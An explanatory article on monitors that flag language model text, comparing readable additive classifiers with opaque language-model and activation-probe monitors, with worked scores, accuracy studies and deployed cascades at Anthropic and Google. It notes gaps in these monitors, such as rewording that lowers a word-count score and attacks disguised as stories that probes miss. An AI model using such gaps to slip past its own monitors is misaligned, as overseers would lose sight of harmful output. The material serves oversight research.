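# Additive, Readable Classifiers as Monitors of Language Model Text

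## What a text monitor, an additive classifier and a post-hoc explanation are

A text monitor is a program that scores a language model's text and flags it when the score passes a set level. Language models produce far more text than people could read, so the monitor picks out the small share that a person should see. Some monitors are formulas over word counts. Others are language models or activation probes, which are small classifiers that take the writing model's internal numbers as input instead of its text.

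Researchers disagree about which kind of monitor deserves trust, and much of the disagreement is about whether a person can find out why an alarm went off. An additive classifier's score is the sum of a separate amount for each feature of the text, so anyone can look up how much each feature added. A neural network's score doesn't come with this breakdown. To get one, someone has to apply a second method to the trained network, and the resulting account of its decision is called a post-hoc explanation.

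### From score to alarm

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a typical monitor. The monitor checks the reasoning and actions of an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) against the user's instructions. If it finds a possible problem, the system can stop the conversation and send an alert, and a person then compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. According to the guide, a flag means that the actions need review, and does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying it, so an action may be complete before the alert is sent.

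The reviewer may be a user or a member of the developer's staff. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), ChatGPT users may have to review a paused action before the task continues. The trade site IT Brief UK reported that the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents checks each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff.

A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for models that work in Bangla, gives an example. Its classifier scores the user's prompt rather than the model's answer, but a threshold works the same way for both. The filter refuses a prompt when the estimated probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.43. A prompt below that level goes to review if the classifier is too unsure, meaning that no class has a probability above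 0.55. All other prompts pass. The researchers tuned these numbers on 348 examples, and they keep a second setting, with refusal at 0.35, for cases where missing an unsafe prompt is worse than refusing a safe one.

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more bad texts but also produces more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. If a monitor reads a million harmless texts a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers get a thousand false alarms a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, modelled reviewers with three different capacities. For all three, the least danger got through when the guard escalated only some of the cases. A cascade can reduce the reviewers' load. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an activation probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.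 The underlying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), points out that the probe can flag more exchanges because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. A sensible threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm as well as on how good the classifier is.

### Scores that add up

A generalized additive model (GAM) computes its score as a constant plus one separate function of each feature:

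g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For a monitor, y is 1 if the text is bad and 0 if it is not, so the expected value E[y] is the probability P that the text is bad. The features x₁ to xₚ might be the counts of p words or phrases in the text. The constant is b, and the value of fⱼ for a given text is feature j's contribution to the sum. The model uses a link function g because the sum can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Classifiers usually use the logit, log(P / (1 − P)), which is the logarithm of the odds. The probability for a sum s is then P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

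If every function is a straight line through zero, fⱼ(xⱼ) = wⱼxⱼ, the model is ordinary logistic regression. *ParamBoost* (2026), a comparison of additive models, treats this as the simplest form of a GAM. When the inputs are word counts, each word gets one weight, and a word that occurs twice contributes twice that weight. In a GAM with curved functions, the first "guaranteed" in a text may add a lot to the score and the fifth almost nothing.

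*BAM* (2026) lists six of the many ways to fit the curves, including neural additive models, which use one small neural network per feature. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is probably the best known method. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released it in the software package InterpretML, described in their 2019 paper *InterpretML*. Training starts with only the constant. For each training text, the algorithm computes the residual, the gap between the true label and the current prediction. It then fits a very small decision tree to those residuals using only the first feature, for instance by splitting the texts into those with and without "guaranteed". It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to f₁, recomputes the residuals, and does the same with the second feature. It cycles through all the features in this way, usually for thousands of rounds. At the end, it combines each feature's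 trees into a single lookup table, so a prediction needs only a few lookups and an addition.

Nori and colleagues train on one feature at a time, in tiny steps, to try to make the order of the features irrelevant. If two features carry nearly the same information, a large first step would give all the credit to whichever came first. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, the default training since February 2024 has combined this turn-taking with "greedy" steps, which can improve accuracy but may change the shape of the curves. Adding the contributions and the constant, then undoing the link function, still gives exactly the model's output.

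The curves describe the fitted model exactly, but they are not the only possible ones and may not be the right ones. Adding 1 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 1 from every value of f₂ would leave every prediction unchanged, so Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, follow the usual convention of centring each function at zero over the training data. The curves are also estimates that would shift with a fresh sample of training data, so Fang and colleagues derive confidence intervals for each curve to help readers tell real effects from noise. Correlation between features is harder to deal with. When one input largely depends on another, a linear model's coefficients no longer give an adequate picture of what each input contributes (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Such cases are common in text,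 where "double the dose", for example, never occurs without "dose".

EBMs' reputation for accuracy comes from results on tabular data. Nori and colleagues compared them with four other methods on five datasets by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset of adult incomes, the EBM scored 0.928, level with the best opaque method and above logistic regression (0.907). On credit-card fraud, logistic regression (0.979) scored slightly higher than the EBM (0.975). These datasets had between 13 and 30 columns. A monitor over words has thousands of features, and word order matters, so these results are weak evidence of how well EBMs classify text.

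### A worked score

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a monitor checks text for dangerous medical advice. A language model writes, "Your doctor may be cautious, but double the dose and relief is guaranteed." The monitor has a constant of −2.0, and three of its features occur in the sentence.

| Term | Contribution | Running sum | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
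| "guaranteed" | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| "doctor" | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| "double the dose" | +1.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The sum is 1.0, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the alarm goes off. A reviewer can see that "double the dose" triggered it, since the probability would have been 0.29 without that phrase. Contributions add up on the logit scale, not as probabilities. The phrase's +1.9 always multiplies the odds by about 6.7, but the change in probability depends on the rest of the sum.

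The monitor gives "Never double the dose" the same +1.9 as "double the dose", because it scores the phrase and has no term for the word before it. A longer phrase or a pairwise interaction (a term that depends on two features together) could fix this, but would add more terms to read.

A feature's contribution is easier to interpret when a classifier has only two classes. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that with three or more classes, a feature can raise one class's score and still lower that class's probability, because it raises another class's score by more.

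### Explaining a network after the fact

The contributions in such a table can't be read directly from a neural network, so several methods estimate them from its inputs and outputs or from its internals. The simplest method computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each input, and treats inputs with steep gradients as important. For text, the inputs are the numbers that represent each word. An input that matters can still have a gradient close to zero, because the output may have levelled off. Integrated gradients address this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, often all zeros, to the actual input.

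LIME works without access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the network on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each word with the average change in output when it is added. Practical versions take shortcuts because there are soon too many orders to try. Attention weights are already inside the network and set how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Some researchers take a large weight as a sign of importance. A language model can also write out reasons, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a justification afterwards.

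SHAP's output can look just like the table above. *NotAI.AI* (2026), a system for detecting machine-written text, feeds 22 features into a large set of decision trees and shows the user the strongest positive and negative SHAP contributions on the logit scale. Unlike the +1.9 for "double the dose" in an additive monitor, which is the same in every text, a SHAP value applies to only one text. The same feature value may get a different SHAP value in another text because the trees allow features to modify each other's effects.

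### When an explanation is faithful

People often call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, but this is hard to check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces this definition with two testable conditions.

The first is agreement. An explanation agrees with a model if it predicts, within a chosen tolerance, how the output changes when somebody changes the input or one of the model's internal variables. SHAP can fail here even when its values add up correctly. For example, if a monitor scores 2 when two phrases both occur and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives each phrase a credit of 1, but deleting either phrase lowers the score by 2.

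The second condition, validity, is that the altered input must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. If we blank out four words of a sentence, a network trained on whole sentences will still produce a number, but that number may reflect how unusual the gaps are more than how important the missing words were.

An additive monitor meets the agreement condition exactly if contributions are counted by feature rather than by word. Deleting "dose" removes both the feature "dose" and the feature "double the dose", and the score changes by exactly the sum of their contributions. The validity condition is also rarely a problem for word counts, since most training texts lack any given phrase. Madsen and colleagues argue that the standard post-hoc methods guarantee neither condition, because ordinary training does not push a network to satisfy them. How often these methods go wrong in practice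 is a separate and disputed question, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) acknowledges in applying SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural classifier of toxic text.

### Explaining the writer and explaining the monitor

We might want to know why the language model wrote the dangerous sentence, or why the monitor flagged it. The contributions in the worked example explain only why the monitor flagged it. The language model may have picked up the advice from a bad web page in its training data or followed a hint in the user's prompt, and the +1.9 for "double the dose" would be the same either way. *NotAI.AI* builds this distinction into its software. The language model that puts the SHAP values into words has instructions to present them only as evidence that the detector used, and to make no claims about where the text came from.

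An activation probe works on the language model's internal state, which brings it closer than a text monitor to explaining why the model wrote something. But as Madsen and colleagues stress, a probe can show that some information is present in that state without showing that the model used it. They propose building the sum into the language model itself, so that their model, Steerling-8B, scores each candidate next word by adding up contributions from named concepts and a remainder that no concept accounts for. This addresses why the model wrote a given word, at least in terms of those concepts. It also requires training the language model that way from the start, whereas anyone can run an additive monitor on text from any model.

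### Three positions on what to trust

Some researchers think a monitor deserves trust only if people can read its whole decision rule. They prefer additive classifiers because these decide by adding up the contributions that people read, whereas a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the decision. Others accept an opaque monitor as long as demanding tests, including attempts to defeat it, have measured how often it misses bad text and how often it flags harmless text. A third group keeps the sum but uses a neural network to supply its inputs, such as scores for named concepts or for pieces of the text. These researchers disagree about how badly post-hoc explanations misrepresent a network, how much accuracy a text monitor loses by being additive, whether features supplied by a network match their labels, and whether people who read the contributions catch mistakes.

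## The case for monitors whose decision rule can be read

Most of the arguments for monitors whose whole rule can be read come from medicine and criminal justice, where statistical models helped decide who went to hospital or to jail long before chatbots existed. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, argues that where even one false alarm or one miss could be too many, analysts should always aim for a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and that "it is unclear that it is ever actually necessary to use a black box".

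### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

The case for readable monitors rests mainly on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.

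If a black box model is too complicated to read, any readable explanation of it must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that matched it on every input would be the same function, and we could use that instead of the black box. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, its user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%, so the user can't rely on the explanation and has no grounds for trusting the model either.

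That last step does not follow if "agree" only means giving the same verdict, because the user can run both models on the text and compare. The harder problem is that two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race carried weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it.

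Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered. Rudin presents two for the same photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A monitor that only highlighted "double the dose" would have a similar fault, since the highlighting wouldn't show how the monitor used the phrase.

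The argument proves that errors exist, but not how large or common they are. It also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The claim "without this phrase, this text would have scored 0.29" can be true of a neural network, and anyone can check it by deleting the phrase and running the network again, but it gives no information about the next text.

### Why additive contributions are exact

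In an additive model, a statement about one feature holds for every text. Write the score as s = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), and change feature i from the value u to the value v while leaving the other features alone. The constant and the other p − 1 terms are the same before and after, so they cancel when we subtract:

s(after) − s(before) = fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(u)

No other feature appears on the right-hand side. The amount in the reviewer's table is one of the numbers the program added to get the score, so there is no second model whose output could differ from the first's. If a feature only records whether a phrase occurs, fᵢ has two values and its curve reduces to one weight, fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(0). If every feature is of this kind, the monitor is an ordinary linear model, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places in the wider family of GAMs, along with the point-scoring systems that doctors use.

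The converse also holds, as long as the features can vary freely. If changing feature i from u to v always shifts a model's score by the same amount, whatever the rest of the text contains, then the model is a GAM. This is because any text's feature values can be reached from all zeros by changing one feature at a time. Each change adds an amount that depends only on that feature, so the final score is a constant plus one function per feature. A fixed list of amounts per feature must therefore be wrong about some text unless the model is additive, which makes Rudin's general claim precise for the kind of explanation that a monitor would display.

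This property is also a limitation, because with separate scores one word can't change the effect of another, as "never double the dose" showed. Adding a pairwise interaction makes this possible, but the effect of changing feature i then depends on the value of feature j, so the reader has to consult a two-way table instead of a single curve.

The weights a monitor displays are also an exact description of the model, not of the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* that different training algorithms can learn different things from the same data, and that it can be unclear which GAM to believe when they contradict each other. Two monitors could give the word "guaranteed" quite different weights and both display them correctly. A reader can see how each monitor treats the word, but still has to judge whether that treatment is right.

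### Asthma and pneumonia

The best evidence that reading a rule can prevent harm comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. Researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

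Another team in the project trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

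The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients, but they shelved the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. They chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, anyone could find the weight and change it.

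Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise interactions on one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't change the average score. The researchers also found problems in the curves that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared protective, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had entered all normal values as zero.

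The study shows that experts can find and repair such errors, but nobody used the corrected model on patients, so it does not show that the repairs save lives. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, a member of the original project recalls that the neural network was accurate on test data. That accuracy did not rule out the error, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) adds in a talk that the uncorrected model suits health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. It needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on treatment.

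### The same error in a text monitor

A company might log its chatbot's medical answers and train a monitor to predict which of them are dangerous. If a pharmacist has corrected every answer about insulin before it went out, the logs will contain many answers with the word "insulin" but hardly any dangerous ones among them, and the monitor might give the word a contribution of −1.5. This contribution summarizes the logs accurately. But suppose the company then saves money by sending the pharmacist only the answers that the monitor flags. The sentence that scored 1.0 for its advice to double the dose would score −0.5 if it also mentioned insulin. Its probability would drop from 0.73 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5, and it would go out without the pharmacist reading it.

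Testing the monitor on more logs wouldn't expose the error, because the pharmacist corrected the insulin answers in those logs too. Someone would have to think of testing it on uncorrected answers about insulin. A person reading the monitor's weights only has to notice that "insulin" makes a text look safer and ask why, although experiments are needed to show how reliably people notice such things.

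The repair would be harder than in the pneumonia model, where asthma was a single column. "Insulin" tends to occur with "glucose", "units" and "injection", and these words probably also have some of the same negative weight, so deleting one term would leave that part of the error in place. Retraining without the word could make the error worse, because the related words would receive more of its weight. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature and retraining changes the remaining curves.

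The company could use a readable model only to find the faults in its data, then clean the data and deploy a neural network. This is a sensible use of a GAM, and Chang and colleagues describe GAMs as a leading tool for it. But the GAM shows only the patterns it has learned itself, and a more flexible network trained on the same data may have learned others. That worry led the pneumonia researchers to shelve their networks, and this approach doesn't fully resolve it.

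### How accurate additive models are on tables

Readable models might not be worth using if they were much less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suspects that this is common, because a finite dataset usually allows many models that fit almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

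In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six standard models, four of them opaque. They used twelve tables, with 205 to 103,904 rows and 8 to 99 features, and scored each model on held-out data in five rounds. An opaque model did best on eight tables and an additive model on five, with one tie counted for both. On the seven classification tasks, the best additive model trailed the best opaque one by at most 0.012 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. On the five tasks of predicting a number, the largest gap in error was 0.019. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

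Their results are slightly less favorable than that. The gap of 0.019 is between errors of 0.060 and 0.041 in predicting bicycle rentals, so the additive model's error was almost 50% higher. One of the two gaps of 0.012 comes from a dataset on airline passengers' satisfaction, where the best "additive" model first blends all the features together. Zschech and colleagues themselves find its curves hardly interpretable when many features are involved. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) was the best model on that dataset with a separate curve for each feature, and it scored 0.945 against 0.963.

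They also left most models at their default settings. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, tuned every model in a search that took 68,500 runs. It compared seven GAMs with seven common models on twenty tables and again found no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding comparison, is less favourable to readable models. Its team checked 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51, and ran 16 models on them, including the EBM. When they combined several tuned versions of each model, the top four were two neural networks and two large collections of decision trees, all of them opaque. But their ranking depends on how often one model beats another, so a model can rank low even if it usually loses by very little.

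The choice among readable models may matter less for a monitor, which classifies text, than for a model that predicts numbers. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tables. EBMs were consistently strong at predicting numbers, but most methods performed similarly on the 79 classification tables, so it was hard to say in advance which to prefer.

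### Why tables don't settle the matter for text

The tables in these studies are small compared with a vocabulary. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets, and found that neither was consistently better. The median dataset had seven features and 1,400 rows. Among the networks whose size the papers reported, the median had 21 parameters, whereas modern language models have billions. The review also found that neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, and a text monitor usually has many examples and many features.

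A second study by Caruana and colleagues comes closest to working with text in this literature. It predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features, including summaries of doctors' notes, and training data from almost 200,000 patients. The table gives the AUROC of each model on both medical tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
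| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairwise interactions | 0.857 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

So having thousands of features doesn't in itself put an additive model at a disadvantage, although the table doesn't include a neural network. On the pneumonia data, the old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the best GAM.

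The more important difference is that a count of past hospital visits means the same thing in every row, whereas the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. Rudin accordingly limits the claim about accuracy, granting that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels and sound. Text falls in between, since a word on its own means far more than a pixel but less than a laboratory result.

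Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid suggests a way around the problem. The data included repair tickets in free text, and the team alternated between reading its models and reprocessing the data. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. So people can turn some text into a good table with enough work. But the team had one narrow subject, and a monitor for a general chatbot has to handle every subject. Only tests on text itself, such as those of linear detectors of machine-written fiction, can measure how much accuracy is lost on text by requiring a model to be additive.

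### Appeals, audits and running costs

A readable rule gives the person whose text set off the alarm something specific to dispute. Rudin notes that European data-protection law may entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision but doesn't make clear that the explanation must be accurate. An additive monitor's contributions are accurate by construction. If a user had quoted "double the dose" from a warning label, they could say so, and the reviewer could subtract the phrase's 1.9 from the score and check whether the text would still set off the alarm. A published rule also lets people catch mistakes in the inputs. If clerks filling in the 130 or so entries for COMPAS got 1% of them wrong at random, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether an error affected the result.

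The reviewer can also see what the rule leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable monitor, a reviewer who sees no feature for the user's age knows to consider separately whether the user is a child.

Before deployment, an auditor can go through the terms one by one. Zschech and colleagues could easily see from the curves that their income models used sex, age and marital status. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, an interactive tool that lets experts edit a model's curves to fit what they know. A complete audit is realistic only for fairly small models. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission had 4,456 terms, too many to examine carefully, so they sorted the terms for each patient by how much each added to the risk. Usually fewer than 100 mattered for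 any one patient. Similarly, a reviewer could thoroughly check any single alarm from a monitor with a large vocabulary, but errors in rare terms could remain until a text contained those terms.

Additive monitors need little compute to run, because they only look up numbers and add them, and usually little to train. In Zschech and colleagues' tests, an EBM never needed more than about 31 seconds per round, although additive models built from small neural networks took up to 50 minutes. Activation probes also need little compute to run, so this advantage isn't unique to readable monitors. Rudin admits that good readable models can take a lot of expert work to build, which may offset part of the compute saved.

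### Should the rule be secret?

One objection to readable rules is that people can use what they read to evade them. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. A good credit score should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy, and then there is no harm in letting people try to raise it. This reply works badly for monitors that count words, because replacing "double the dose" with "take two at once" lowers the score and leaves the advice just as dangerous. A developer could show the rule to auditors and keep it from users, but users would then lose much of the benefit of being able to appeal.

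Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule would still permit an opaque text monitor that beat every readable one, and some advocates would object to that. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) says that the builders of readable models believe full transparency has value even when a black box is sometimes more accurate. The pneumonia researchers acted on that belief when they gave up the more accurate network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

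## The case for opaque monitors that have been tested

The pneumonia researchers chose a model they could correct, but it predicted deaths less accurately than the networks they rejected. A developer who makes the same choice for a text monitor may let through harmful texts that an opaque monitor would have caught, and a readable rule doesn't help the people those texts hurt. Some researchers would therefore judge any monitor by its error rates on hard, varied and new texts.

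Doctors often use treatments that have been shown to work before anyone knows how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades because experience showed that it relieved pain, although nobody knew how. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar standard for medical AI. Under this standard, which they call computational reliabilism, evidence that an algorithm is reliable can justify believing its results, even if nobody can follow its inner steps. They add that if a second program explains how the black box works, users still need a reason to believe that program, which may be just as opaque.

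That objection applies to post-hoc explanations but not to additive monitors, which have no second program. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, because someone still has to work out what would be best for the patient. This matters less for a monitor whose alarms only lead to a review than for one that blocks text on its own. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* makes the more practical objection that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Doctors can ignore a tool they distrust, but a monitor screens every text whether or not its reviewers trust it. Reviewers who distrust its alarms may still dismiss them too quickly.

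Supporters of testing can also answer the asthma example. The test data could not reveal that error because the asthma patients in them had received intensive care, and doctors could hardly withhold that care to get better data. A text monitor is easier to test. In the insulin example, the company could ask the pharmacist to grade a random sample of the chatbot's uncorrected answers, then compare the monitor's verdicts with the grades. With a large enough sample, the dangerous insulin answers would show up among the monitor's misses even if nobody had suspected a problem with insulin. When harmful answers are rare, however, the pharmacist has to grade a great many answers to find a few harmful ones.

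### Why small differences in error rates matter

Suppose a language model produces 1,000,000 texts a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 90 harmful texts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless texts instead, that is about 1,000 false alarms a day, and 8.3% of its alarms are right.

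In general, if a share π of the texts is harmful, and the monitor catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When harmful texts are this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Cutting f to a tenth of its value therefore makes the share of correct alarms about nine times as large, whereas raising t from 90% to 100% increases it by only about a ninth.

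If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen alarms a day, they will find about 9 of the 100 harmful texts when the false alarm rate is 1%, and about 83 when it is 0.1%. Yet the monitor's overall accuracy rises only from 99.0% to 99.9%. If only an opaque monitor could reach the lower false alarm rate, reviewers using a readable one would miss about 74 more harmful texts a day. AUROC can also obscure such differences, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far more alarms than reviewers could read.

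### Language models and probes as monitors

Many opaque monitors are language models. Developers prompt an existing model to judge a text or fine-tune one, which means training it further on labelled examples. These monitors can use word order and context, but running one as large as the model it watches could double the cost.

An activation probe takes much less compute because the writing model has already produced the numbers the probe uses. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It is therefore additive in form, but its inputs are thousands of unnamed numbers, so a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

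*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how well monitors that use little compute perform. The researchers trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on about 6,500 other harmful prompts, some disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data, and on harmless prompts that included many borderline cases. Since a usable monitor must raise few false alarms, they compared catch rates only at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and gave extra weight to the low end.

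For comparison, the team trained standalone classifiers from smaller models, which needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest of these, because averaging dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long text. Another probe scored every token, kept a running average and used its highest value. It performed between the 2% and 9% models with almost no extra compute. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as the 25% model. When the team used either the second probe or the retrained layer as a filter in front of a full-sized classifier, compute fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

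Cunningham and colleagues used prompts from human attackers who had been trying to get past other classifiers, and did not let anyone attack these monitors directly. They also mention probes on sparse autoencoder features, but note that plain linear probes are hard to beat.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic examples and activations from one middle layer of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. Before training, they removed examples that a word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". On six datasets from other sources, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models that needed about a million times as much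 computation.

The results were less impressive at a usable threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model 55%. If such cases were as rare as the harmful texts in the example above, the probe would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 43 would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

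McKenzie and colleagues also found that the probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they deleted "emergency". They had to find this mistake by trying out sentences. A word-based monitor could easily make the same mistake, but a reader might spot the large weight on "emergency" in advance.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying research on detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other material, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. They chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.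 The table shows error rates for a prompted language model and three probes, which differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens.

| Monitor | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
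| Probe, weighted average over the prompt | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe, plain average over the prompt | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The weighted-average probe misses most long attacks, but a developer who tested only short ones would see little difference between it and the ten-token probe. All four monitors miss many attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token probe for further work. Its weighted average error across all the tests was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

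Anthropic has tested a similar combination on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in December 2025 the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a fine-tuned language model, and that the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would be about 500 flags per million outputs. False alarms are only some of these flags, so the false alarm rate can hardly have been higher than 0.05%. For exchanges that reach the language model, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the language model's. A reviewer could see exactly how much each contributed to the final score, but not what in the text produced either contribution.

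Anthropic also had people try to break the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is much stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because the attackers could adapt to the monitor. But the testing covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence of how well the system would detect, for example, bad medical advice.

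### Setting a threshold that limits errors

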